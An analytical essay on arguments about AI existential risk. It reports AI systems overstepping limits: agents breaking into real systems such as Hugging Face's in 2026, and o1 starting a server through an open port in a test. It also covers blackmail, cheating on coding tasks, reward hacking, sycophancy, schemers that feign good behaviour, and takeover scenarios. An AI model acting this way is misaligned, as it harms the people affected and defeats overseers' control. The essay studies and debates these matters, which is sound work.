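Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk for years, doubts that failing to give an AI exactly the right goals would have to be fatal. He disclosed that he was about to start a job at Anthropic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he grants that an AI which pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But he thinks developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse any chance to seize power. Such an AI could have quite strange motives and still be safe, just as image-recognition software can be reliable enough to use even though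 it makes mistakes no human would. He admits that an AI might find a loophole in its own refusals, and he still thinks depending on such systems is extremely dangerous. His objection is a good reason to be less than 99% sure of this premise, but not to dismiss it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say the outcome of a conflict between humans and a superintelligence is an "easy call". They compare it to a human playing chess against the program Stockfish, where nobody can predict the program's moves but everybody knows it will win. The comparison is a good answer to people who think a forecaster must describe every step. However, people know Stockfish will win because they have seen the results of a great many games, and no one has ever played against a superintelligence. People may also be able to restrict an AI's access to what it would need to win, which a chess player can't do to Stockfish. Kraus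 suggests several obstacles that might stop an AI, including better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, other AI models that monitor its messages, and perhaps billions of rival AI agents.

The claim that there will be no second attempt depends on a sudden change from AIs too weak to kill everyone to an AI that can. Critics have long disputed that the change would be sudden. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) worked through a numbered version of the argument and doubted that AIs would gain abilities very rapidly. If they gain them gradually, developers may be able to make AI safer by trial and error, as engineers did with cars and planes.

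### Steps that must all happen, and routes that need only one

An argument is conjunctive if several things must all happen to cause a disaster, and disjunctive if any one of them would be enough. If six steps are all necessary and each has a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. At 80% each, it falls to 26%, which was the problem with long chains of the kind Pinker complained about. If there are instead five independent routes to disaster, each with only a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance of disaster.

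The assumption that the routes are independent matters a lot here. If the five routes always opened together, the total would be 10%, and if no two ever did, it would be 50%. Telling ten stories about how an AI might take over, rather than one, adds little to the total probability if all ten require the same unlikely event at the start.

Carlsmith made the best-known conjunctive estimate in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

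| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
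| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

This method lets readers see where they disagree, but modest changes to the probabilities have large effects on the result. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would bring the overall estimate to about 12%. Carlsmith himself had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by the following year.

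In his 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares instead listed what would have to go right. The world would have to be in a state where someone could use advanced AI to make things go well, researchers would have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that built the AI would have to use it well. Any one failure would be enough to cause ruin. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, to take an invented figure, the chance of meeting all three would be 12.5%, and the chance of ruin 87.5%.

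Soares's list is also a conjunction, but its steps lead to survival, so optimists can object to it just as pessimists object to Carlsmith's. A forecaster who uses one kind of list should write out the other as well. If a forecaster lists six steps to disaster and six to survival, and gives every step an 80% chance, disaster and survival each come out at 26%. The two should add up to 100%, so the forecaster has either set at least one probability too low or left out some other way for things to end.

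Yudkowsky calls one version of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each and got an overall chance of roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways. When people estimate a later stage, they forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened, although a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They also overlook ways of reaching the end without passing every stage.

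All three mistakes are common, but naming them doesn't show that a particular forecaster has made them. Events with a 2% chance do happen, so Trump's victory is only moderate evidence against Silver's estimate. Carlsmith explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier steps had happened, and he gave one step 95%, so the charge fits him less well than it fits Silver. Someone who thinks his answer is too low still has to say which figure is wrong, or describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't require one of his steps. A pessimist who refused to multiply at all would make a worse mistake, because a chain of uncertain steps is less likely than its least likely step.

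Alexander says in his review that multiplying the probabilities of several doubtful steps is a reasonable way to answer the case for AI danger. But he thinks it is hard to choose probabilities that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the nightmare happening within a decade. This seems too strong, since six steps at 60% each come to just under 5%, and Carlsmith first got 5% for a period of nearly fifty years. Very low estimates are harder to defend. To get down to 0.1%, a sceptic would need to give each of the six steps a probability of about 32%, even after assuming that the earlier steps had all gone wrong.

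### Counting the possible goals

Another argument for the same conclusion counts possible outcomes rather than going through a series of steps. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, and that most states of the world it could aim for would leave nobody alive. People need clean air, food, a particular range of temperatures and so on, and an AI pursuing a randomly chosen goal is unlikely to provide them. On this view, not knowing what the AI will want is no reason to expect a good outcome, just as someone who has forgotten the code to a safe shouldn't expect a random one to work.

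It is hard to dispute that possible bad goals far outnumber good ones. But it is also hard to infer from this how likely an AI is to end up with a bad goal, because training doesn't choose goals at random. Builders produce houses even though there are far more ways to arrange bricks in a heap.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were mainly attacking the narrower claim that most goals that would make an AI score well in training belong to schemers, AIs that behave well only to gain power later. They pointed out that similar counting would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and then sees ten new photographs. All 1,024 ways to label them are compatible with a perfect score in training, but only one is completely right, so by this count the network has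 almost no chance. In practice, networks often do very well on new photographs, because training strongly favours some patterns over others.

Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He thought they should count the different internal programs a network could end up with, giving more weight to simple ones. That would explain why networks recognise new photographs, since the simple programs tend to be the ones that work. He thought schemers were still a worry, because many simple programs would behave well in training for the wrong reasons. In a 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith had already called his own version a "hazy" counting argument and given it only some weight.

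Another difference between photographs and goals is that the new photographs resemble the old ones, whereas the pessimists worry about a situation that never comes up in training, in which an AI really could take over. Two goals might lead to the same behaviour on every training example and to completely different behaviour in that situation. Belrose and Pope therefore show that counting alone can't support a figure like 95%, but they don't show that the goals will be good. To decide that, people need evidence about which goals training favours.

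Some of this evidence is encouraging. Carlsmith notes that evolution couldn't have given humans a direct motive to spread their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. AI models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early on, before developers train them to behave. A model could understand honesty without caring about it, but it is easier to build a motive from a concept the model already has.

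### Could anything refute the theory?

In their essay, Barnett and colleagues mainly object that nothing could refute the book's theory. They don't expect Yudkowsky and Soares to offer evidence from an actual murderous superintelligence, but they argue that a theory about how training works should also predict something about today's systems. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can test it in time.

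Barnett and colleagues examine the six pieces of evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. These include AI models that blackmailed people in tests, models that cheated on programming tasks, a chatbot that flattered its users excessively, and xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are just what we should expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all very human, so the evidence fits a theory of "human drives" better.

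Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares explain away good behaviour. The appendix says that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, since its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspicion of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. They conclude that the book has more in common with theology than with science, because it uses long chains of reasoning about extremely powerful beings that don't exist.

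Critics of the essay by Barnett and colleagues have answered some of this well. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader reposted it, one commenter argued that many dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so the case has to rest on logic until then. The fact that a bridge has held up bicycles would be a poor reason to reject a calculation that it will collapse under a heavy lorry. Another commenter thought the dispute over alien drives was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish human motives could be just as deadly. In a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. added that some AI quirks are strange, such as the fascination with spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed. S.K. also said that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so it is no surprise that none has seriously tried.

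The essay says that the theory makes no testable predictions, but it also says that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If the theory predicts such plots, their absence is evidence against it, and the theory is falsifiable. The two complaints are compatible only if the theory is so vague that its defenders can drop a prediction when it fails. Barnett and colleagues may mean this, since they say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models and have always found their theory compatible with new evidence.

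Yudkowsky had long stressed that an AI might become powerful by repeatedly improving itself, but deep learning produced powerful systems without that. In a published discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether this should make people doubt another of his central ideas, that capable AIs will choose actions based on their consequences. Yudkowsky answered that the two ideas were very different and that the second was much simpler. He may be right that one idea can be wrong without the other being wrong, but someone whose general way of thinking about AI has missed a major development should become at least a little less confident in the rest of it.

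The "human drives" theory is also hard to refute. People have been kind, cruel, honest, treacherous and obsessive, so nearly anything an AI does will resemble something humans have done. The theory therefore predicts very little about the next model. Likewise, nobody can confirm the forecast that superintelligence will turn out fine until somebody builds one.

The two sides disagree about how far training controls a system's goals, which researchers can study now. Barnett and colleagues say evolution is a poor comparison because it can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which developers use to train networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will predictably condemn lending money at interest if everyone in the surrounding culture does. S.K. replied that cultures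 have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly, with less success. A commenter on the forum added that adjusting every connection doesn't amount to control, since developers don't know what most connections do and choose their scoring rules largely by trial and error. This seems right about present methods, though it leaves open how well those methods will work on stronger systems.

### Good behaviour has to count too

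Yudkowsky himself wrote one of the clearest explanations of how to avoid an unfalsifiable theory, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, also on Read the Sequences. He begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt.

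In probability theory, this can't work. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that someone may or may not see. Then:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given no E) × P(no E)

A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after looking for evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If finding the evidence would raise their estimate, failing to find it must lower it. A pessimist who becomes more worried when an AI misbehaves must become less worried when one behaves well.

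Carlsmith thinks many people who worry about alignment want to "have the evidence both ways". They treat the threatening outbursts of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the scarcity of such outbursts as evidence that it is easy. He allows that someone could claim to learn nothing from either and mention the outbursts only as illustrations, but anyone who counts the outbursts as evidence should also count their scarcity.

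An incident and a quiet release, meaning one with no incident, don't have to change a forecaster's confidence by the same amount. Suppose that each new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident if the pessimists' theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. An incident multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 5. A quiet release multiplies them by 0.9 divided by 0.98, or about 0.92. A pessimist who reacts strongly to one incident and barely reacts to one quiet release is therefore being consistent. But ten quiet releases in a row would cut the odds by more than half, and 19 would cancel out the incident, so it is a mistake to ignore their combined effect.

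Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that good behaviour is almost certain either way, because developers train for it and an AI that wanted power would hide it. This is reasonable for polite conversation, but less convincing for agents that use new tools in unfamiliar situations, where nobody has trained every response. Also, if a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then the theory doesn't lead us to expect clumsy blackmail by a weak AI, and such blackmail can't be strong evidence for the theory.

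### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered real computer systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face in July. These intrusions are better evidence than anything a chatbot says about itself, because they are actions, and they went beyond the limits people had set for the agents.

Neither side had put a number on such an event. Yudkowsky and Soares consider what happens along the way a "hard call" that nobody can make. But they did expect AIs to work around obstacles to their goals, and AI Frontiers recounts their example. OpenAI's o1 model was being tested on retrieving files by breaking into computers, and one server had been left off by mistake. The model found an open port and started the server itself. An agent that breaks into a real company's systems looks like a more serious case of the same behavior.

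Barnett and colleagues had said that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend). They also expected a long intermediate period in which AIs could resist control in some circumstances, while people noticed and corrected the problems. Incidents like those of 2026 fit that description fairly well, but they fit less well with the claim that models had become dramatically more controllable with each version.

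An invented example shows what the incidents could do to someone who had started out undecided between three theories:

| Theory | Probability before | Chance of such incidents if it is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book is right about how training shapes goals | 33% | 80% | 57% |
| AIs have familiar faults that developers can correct | 33% | 50% | 36% |
| Making AIs behave well is easy | 33% | 10% | 7% |

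The view that good behaviour is easy loses the most probability, but Barnett and colleagues don't need to hold that view. The odds between the book's theory and theirs move only from even to 1.6 to 1 in favour of the book's. Someone who had given the book's theory a 1% chance and theirs 99% would now give the book's less than 2%.

Pessimists also shouldn't get special credit for having expected AIs to cheat. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues traced reward hacking back to a 1998 paper, published before MIRI existed. To train a simulated cyclist to ride to a target, researchers had rewarded it for moving closer but forgotten to penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

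Knowing why the agents broke in would do more to distinguish the theories than knowing that they did. If an agent did it to score better on a task that people had given it, it was doing what the cyclist did, with much worse consequences. If it was pursuing a purpose of its own that nobody recognised, that would be strong evidence for alien drives. Before these incidents, Carlsmith wrote that he had not yet seen especially worrying cases of AIs going rogue for strange long-term goals, and that most of the bad behaviour served purposes people could understand, such as finishing the task. He warned that this could change fast. Even if the agents were only trying to score better, the break-ins support the premise that trained systems push past obstacles, but they add little support for the claims that those systems' goals will be fatal and that humans would lose.

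The aftermath counts slightly against the book's picture of an unsuspecting world. Its longest story is about an AI named Sable, which carries out cyberattacks that intelligence agencies blame on human hackers, and Kraus finds this implausible. People did trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. (An attack that nobody traced to an AI would not be on anyone's list, of course.)

The next generations of agents will provide more informative evidence. If developers correct the faults and more capable agents stop breaking in, we should think it more likely that Barnett and colleagues are right. A year without known break-ins would be weaker evidence for their view, though, if the agents had only learned to hide them better. If agents find new ways in after each correction, it becomes more likely that Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

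## Whether powerful tools always tip towards bad outcomes

Some people expect AI to end badly for a reason that has nothing to do with how developers train it. They think powerful tools always do more harm than good in the end, and AI may be the most powerful tool yet. This view usually mixes up four claims:

- Every powerful tool does more harm than good.
- As tools become more powerful, the harm they can do grows faster than the benefit.
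- Most tools may be fine, but one sufficiently destructive tool is enough to ruin everything.
- Any risk, however small, becomes nearly certain if people keep taking it for ever.

The claim that every powerful tool tips towards bad outcomes has so far been false. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), worries about dangerous inventions more than most people, yet he calls the overall effect of technology to date overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown roughly a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen in the last two centuries. Some inventions, probably including cigarettes, have done more harm than good, but people often reduce the harm once they notice it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) cites smoking and pedestrian road collisions in the United Kingdom, both of which rose and then fell, partly because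 of deliberate measures such as speed limits.

The same history is hardly any evidence against the claim that one tool would be enough. Suppose people have made 200 major inventions, and one in every 1,000 possible inventions would destroy the civilisation that made it. The chance of getting through all 200 safely would be 0.999 to the 200th power, or 82%. If no invention were that dangerous, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so a spotless record should barely reassure anyone. (It would be strong evidence against a rate of one in ten, except that nobody would be alive to notice a worse record.)

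### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things.

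Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

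Bostrom's main example begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk in 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but curious students would have worked out why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have banned glass and raided homes to find it, but extortionists and nihilists would still have blown up many more cities.

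The example depends more on how many people there are than on how wicked they are. If only one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of 8 billion contains about 8,000 of them. If a single attack could kill billions, as an engineered disease might, one such person in a billion would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could be a black ball into four types:

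| Type | What makes the technology devastating | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states or organisations have an incentive to use it destructively | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |
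| 0 | It carries a hidden risk that people discover only by using it | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

American nuclear scientists once had to calculate whether a hidden risk was real. In 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might conceivably ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues worked out that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954 scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the scientists made their mistake in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

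In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage as technology advances, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. This is a good reply to the claim that the world is already becoming steadily more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, since no trend would have preceded Szilard's imaginary discovery.

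Hanson also worries that extreme but unlikely cases lead to bad policy, as lawyers say hard cases make bad law. For example, Bostrom says a general ability to prevent such disasters would require much greater surveillance and much stronger global government, but a government with those powers could cause a lasting catastrophe of its own. Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled whether the protection is worth that risk.

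The urn is also misleading in one respect, because inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect each other. A vaccine can make an earlier discovery in biology less dangerous. Bostrom allows for this: he says a vulnerability closes when somebody invents affordable protection against it. But his hypothesis has no deadline, so no number of safe inventions could refute it. He calls its truth an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That seems about right, and it is a reason to examine each new technology for danger, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to be a black ball.

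### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Defenders get better tools too, so more power doesn't necessarily mean more destruction, even though it is easier to smash a window than to make one. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment helps the attacker when both sides are investing little and the defender when both are investing a lot. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

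In the case of software, an attacker needs to find a flaw that the defender has missed. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, more searching at first turns up flaws that only the attacker knows about, but in the long run the defender finds everything there is to find. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that each side independently finds a share *p* of them. On average, the number that the attacker finds and the defender misses is:

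20 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 1.8 to exploit. The attacker has 5 at 50%, 1.8 again at 90%, and 0.2 at 99%. An AI model that raised both sides from 10% to 50% would make the program much less safe, but a better model that raised them to 99% would make it safer than it was at 10%.

This assumes that both sides have the same tools, that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and that nobody adds new ones. Hospitals with old software and no spare staff often can't fix flaws quickly, and most programmers add new code every week.

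Against some weapons, defences may never become good enough. A missile shield that stopped 99% of 1,000 nuclear warheads would let 10 through. Better defences can also make war more likely. *You don’t understand the offense defense balance pt 1* points out that anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilising, since a country that trusts its shield may be readier to attack. Bostrom describes a similar problem with hardened missile silos. They protect a country's ability to strike back, but enough of them would also let it destroy the other side's missiles first. Powerful tools therefore don't favour harm as a general rule, because the outcome depends on the technology, who has it and what they fear.

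In 2026 this became a large part of the argument about AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they didn't mean unimportant. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action.

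Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption protects nobody from attackers, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company. Their case for optimism about misuse therefore depends on defence. Their best evidence is the history of automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defence because defenders paid for most of their development and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

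They admit that the early internet is a less reassuring precedent. For a while attackers had the upper hand completely, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect a rough period with AI too, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They don't think governments can prevent it by restricting the best models, because they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind. They argue that governments should instead use those months, and a good deal of money, to improve resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

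How much a head start of a few months helps defenders depends on how quickly they act. If defenders get a capability four months before attackers do, but a hospital takes a year to install the fixes, the hospital is exposed for eight months.

Fuzzers are a good precedent for AI that finds flaws, but a weaker one for agents that can find a flaw, break in and decide what to do next. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that agents could do this to a real technology company, which presumably had better security than most hospitals. One successful attack can't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, though, because the attacks that defenders stop rarely make the news. It would be more informative to measure how long flaws go unfixed after an AI first becomes able to find them, and whether that time is getting shorter.

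Biology may be different. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that an attacker would still need materials, special equipment and practical skill, and that companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA more strictly. But a software company can send out a fix overnight, while a new vaccine takes months at best, so success in defending computers would be only weak evidence about defending people against a new disease.

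### A small risk repeated for ever

Roman Yampolskiy is nearly certain of catastrophe, partly because superintelligence would have to be controlled permanently. In an interview, he compared such control to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out the premises of his argument. He argues that guaranteeing safety would be like writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that an existential mistake allows no second chance.

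He is probably right that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. But most bugs don't kill anyone, and a disaster can be possible without being likely. His argument supports near certainty only if people keep taking a risk that never becomes small enough.

The arithmetic of repetition is simple. If each of *n* attempts has an independent chance *p* of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

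1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Fifty technologies, each with a 1% risk of disaster, have a combined risk of about 39%. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand. This is the strongest form of the argument that disaster always comes eventually, and it applies even without wicked people or badly designed machines.

However, this argument fails if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 2% each year, so that it is 0.098% in the second year. The yearly risks then add up to 0.1% divided by 0.02, or 5%, so the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is just under 5%. If the risk grew by 2% a year instead, the chance would be about 27% in the first century alone.

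As long as no single year is certain to bring catastrophe, catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. Even then, it may be too far away to matter. If each year's risk were 0.1% divided by the number of the year (0.1% in the first year, 0.05% in the second, about 0.033% in the third), the risks would add up to infinity and catastrophe would eventually be certain. But the chance of it happening within the first billion years would be only about 2%.

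The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, and for many risks they aren't. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, someone might have put the chance of it setting the atmosphere on fire at 1%. By the formula, the chance over a hundred tests would have been 63%. But whether such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere was a fixed physical fact, so after the first test didn't, the risk from a similar bomb was practically nothing.

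Doubt about AI is partly of this kind. A forecaster who says 10% because they are unsure whether anyone can control a superintelligence shouldn't add another 10% for each new one. If the first few turn out safe, that is evidence that control is possible, and the estimate for the next should fall, though not to zero, because the next might be much more capable or have a worse owner.

### Four technologies that people had to correct

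Whether risk falls over time depends on whether people can correct their mistakes, which past technologies show them doing with varying amounts of luck.

Aviation is the best example of a powerful tool becoming safer. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it until the metal cracked near an opening in the cabin. Designers built later airliners to withstand these pressure changes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that early aviation companies competed by neglecting safety, as steamboat and mining companies had, until regulation made them bear the costs. Luck played little part. A crash kills a few hundred people at most, and everyone else can learn from it.

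Luck mattered more with the ozone layer. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the industry could have chosen similar compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs does. The damage would then have been worldwide by the 1970s, before anyone was ready to deal with it.

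Biologists took precautions before anything went wrong with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment when other scientists objected. In 1974 he and several colleagues called for a pause in the riskiest work, and the next year scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with containment rules. Regulators relaxed the rules as the danger came to look smaller, and by the early 1980s diabetics were injecting human insulin made by altered bacteria. The research has caused no known epidemic. The caution may have prevented one, but more likely the organisms were never as dangerous as people feared. The episode is therefore better evidence that scientists can pause research and resume it than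 that pausing prevents disasters.

Nuclear weapons are the least reassuring case. The two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, according to Bostrom, and historians have since found several incidents that seem to have brought the world close to using them. Submarines helped by letting each side hit back after a surprise attack, which gave both less reason to strike first. Treaties helped too, and only nine countries have the weapons. Scholars still disagree about how much luck had to do with avoiding nuclear war, and the fact that none has happened is weak evidence either way. If the yearly risk had been 1% since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 46%. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 93%. Avoiding nuclear war so far therefore only doubles the odds in favour of the lower figure.

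People made aircraft safer by studying crashes. They can't learn to avoid nuclear war by trial and error, so they have had to rely on near misses and theory. Pessimists think the same will be true of superintelligence, while many sceptics think people will be able to learn from its failures as they did with aircraft.

### Whether AI allows a second try

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can control without first making it share their values. They would rely on methods engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic shutdown when something looks wrong, and giving each system only the access its job requires. They also think the way organisations adopt technology will protect people. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long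 before anyone put such a machine in charge of something important.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from self-driving cars is fairly good. Waymo has been cautious and is well ahead, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and lost their places in the market. But the harm from a car crash is easy to see, and they acknowledge that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is much harder to prove what caused the harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large exception.

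The 2026 break-ins are a problem for this account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took access to its systems rather than earning it through good behaviour in less important jobs. Limiting what an organisation gives an AI agent protects people only if the agent can't get much more for itself. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six claims, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic making this point, would like it to be true. This is another accusation of bias, and it doesn't address the argument about control.

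Alexander also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor classify the risk of catastrophic misalignment. They call it speculative because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The distinction is useful because it shows why research is valuable, but it doesn't make the risk smaller in the meantime, and 2% was the right number to act on before those measurements came in.

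Yudkowsky and Soares support their premise that developers get no second attempt by distinguishing the time before AI becomes able to kill everyone from the time after. In the first period, engineers can test their methods on AIs that are too weak to resist correction. Those methods must already work by the second, because an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares this to the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had slowly leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on the ground could easily miss a fault that takes eleven months in space to develop.

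Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between the time before AIs can take over the world and the time after. They expect a long intermediate period in which people could still correct AIs. Like Microsoft, these AIs would be too powerful for anyone to switch off like a simple tool, but nowhere near powerful enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered the objection that AI might improve slowly with an analogy about people who enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, once they are mature they will act together to roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues fairly reply that nobody knows anything about how to raise a dragon.

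Carlsmith pointed out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely and practice doesn't teach people enough. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a single try at not being poisoned, but hardly anyone worries about it, because poisoning is so unlikely. People landed on the moon at the first attempt because they had practised in similar enough conditions.

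Yudkowsky's defenders say this is what he has always meant. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, several of them complained that critics keep reminding him that people can learn from weaker AIs. He doesn't deny that, but the question is whether they will learn enough. Others thought his earlier writing had blurred these two points, and that his new essay doesn't show how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. They are right that the argument depends on this and that the example of a lost space probe can't settle it.

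One commenter described another way learning can fail, in which engineers have enough warning to prevent an accident but it happens anyway. If the account is accurate, at least two Soviet specialists had calculated before the Chernobyl accident how that type of reactor could explode, and described this in secret reports. Their superiors reportedly thought the repair was too expensive for such a small risk, so they put a prohibition in the manual instead. But the control room didn't display the number that operators needed to obey it.

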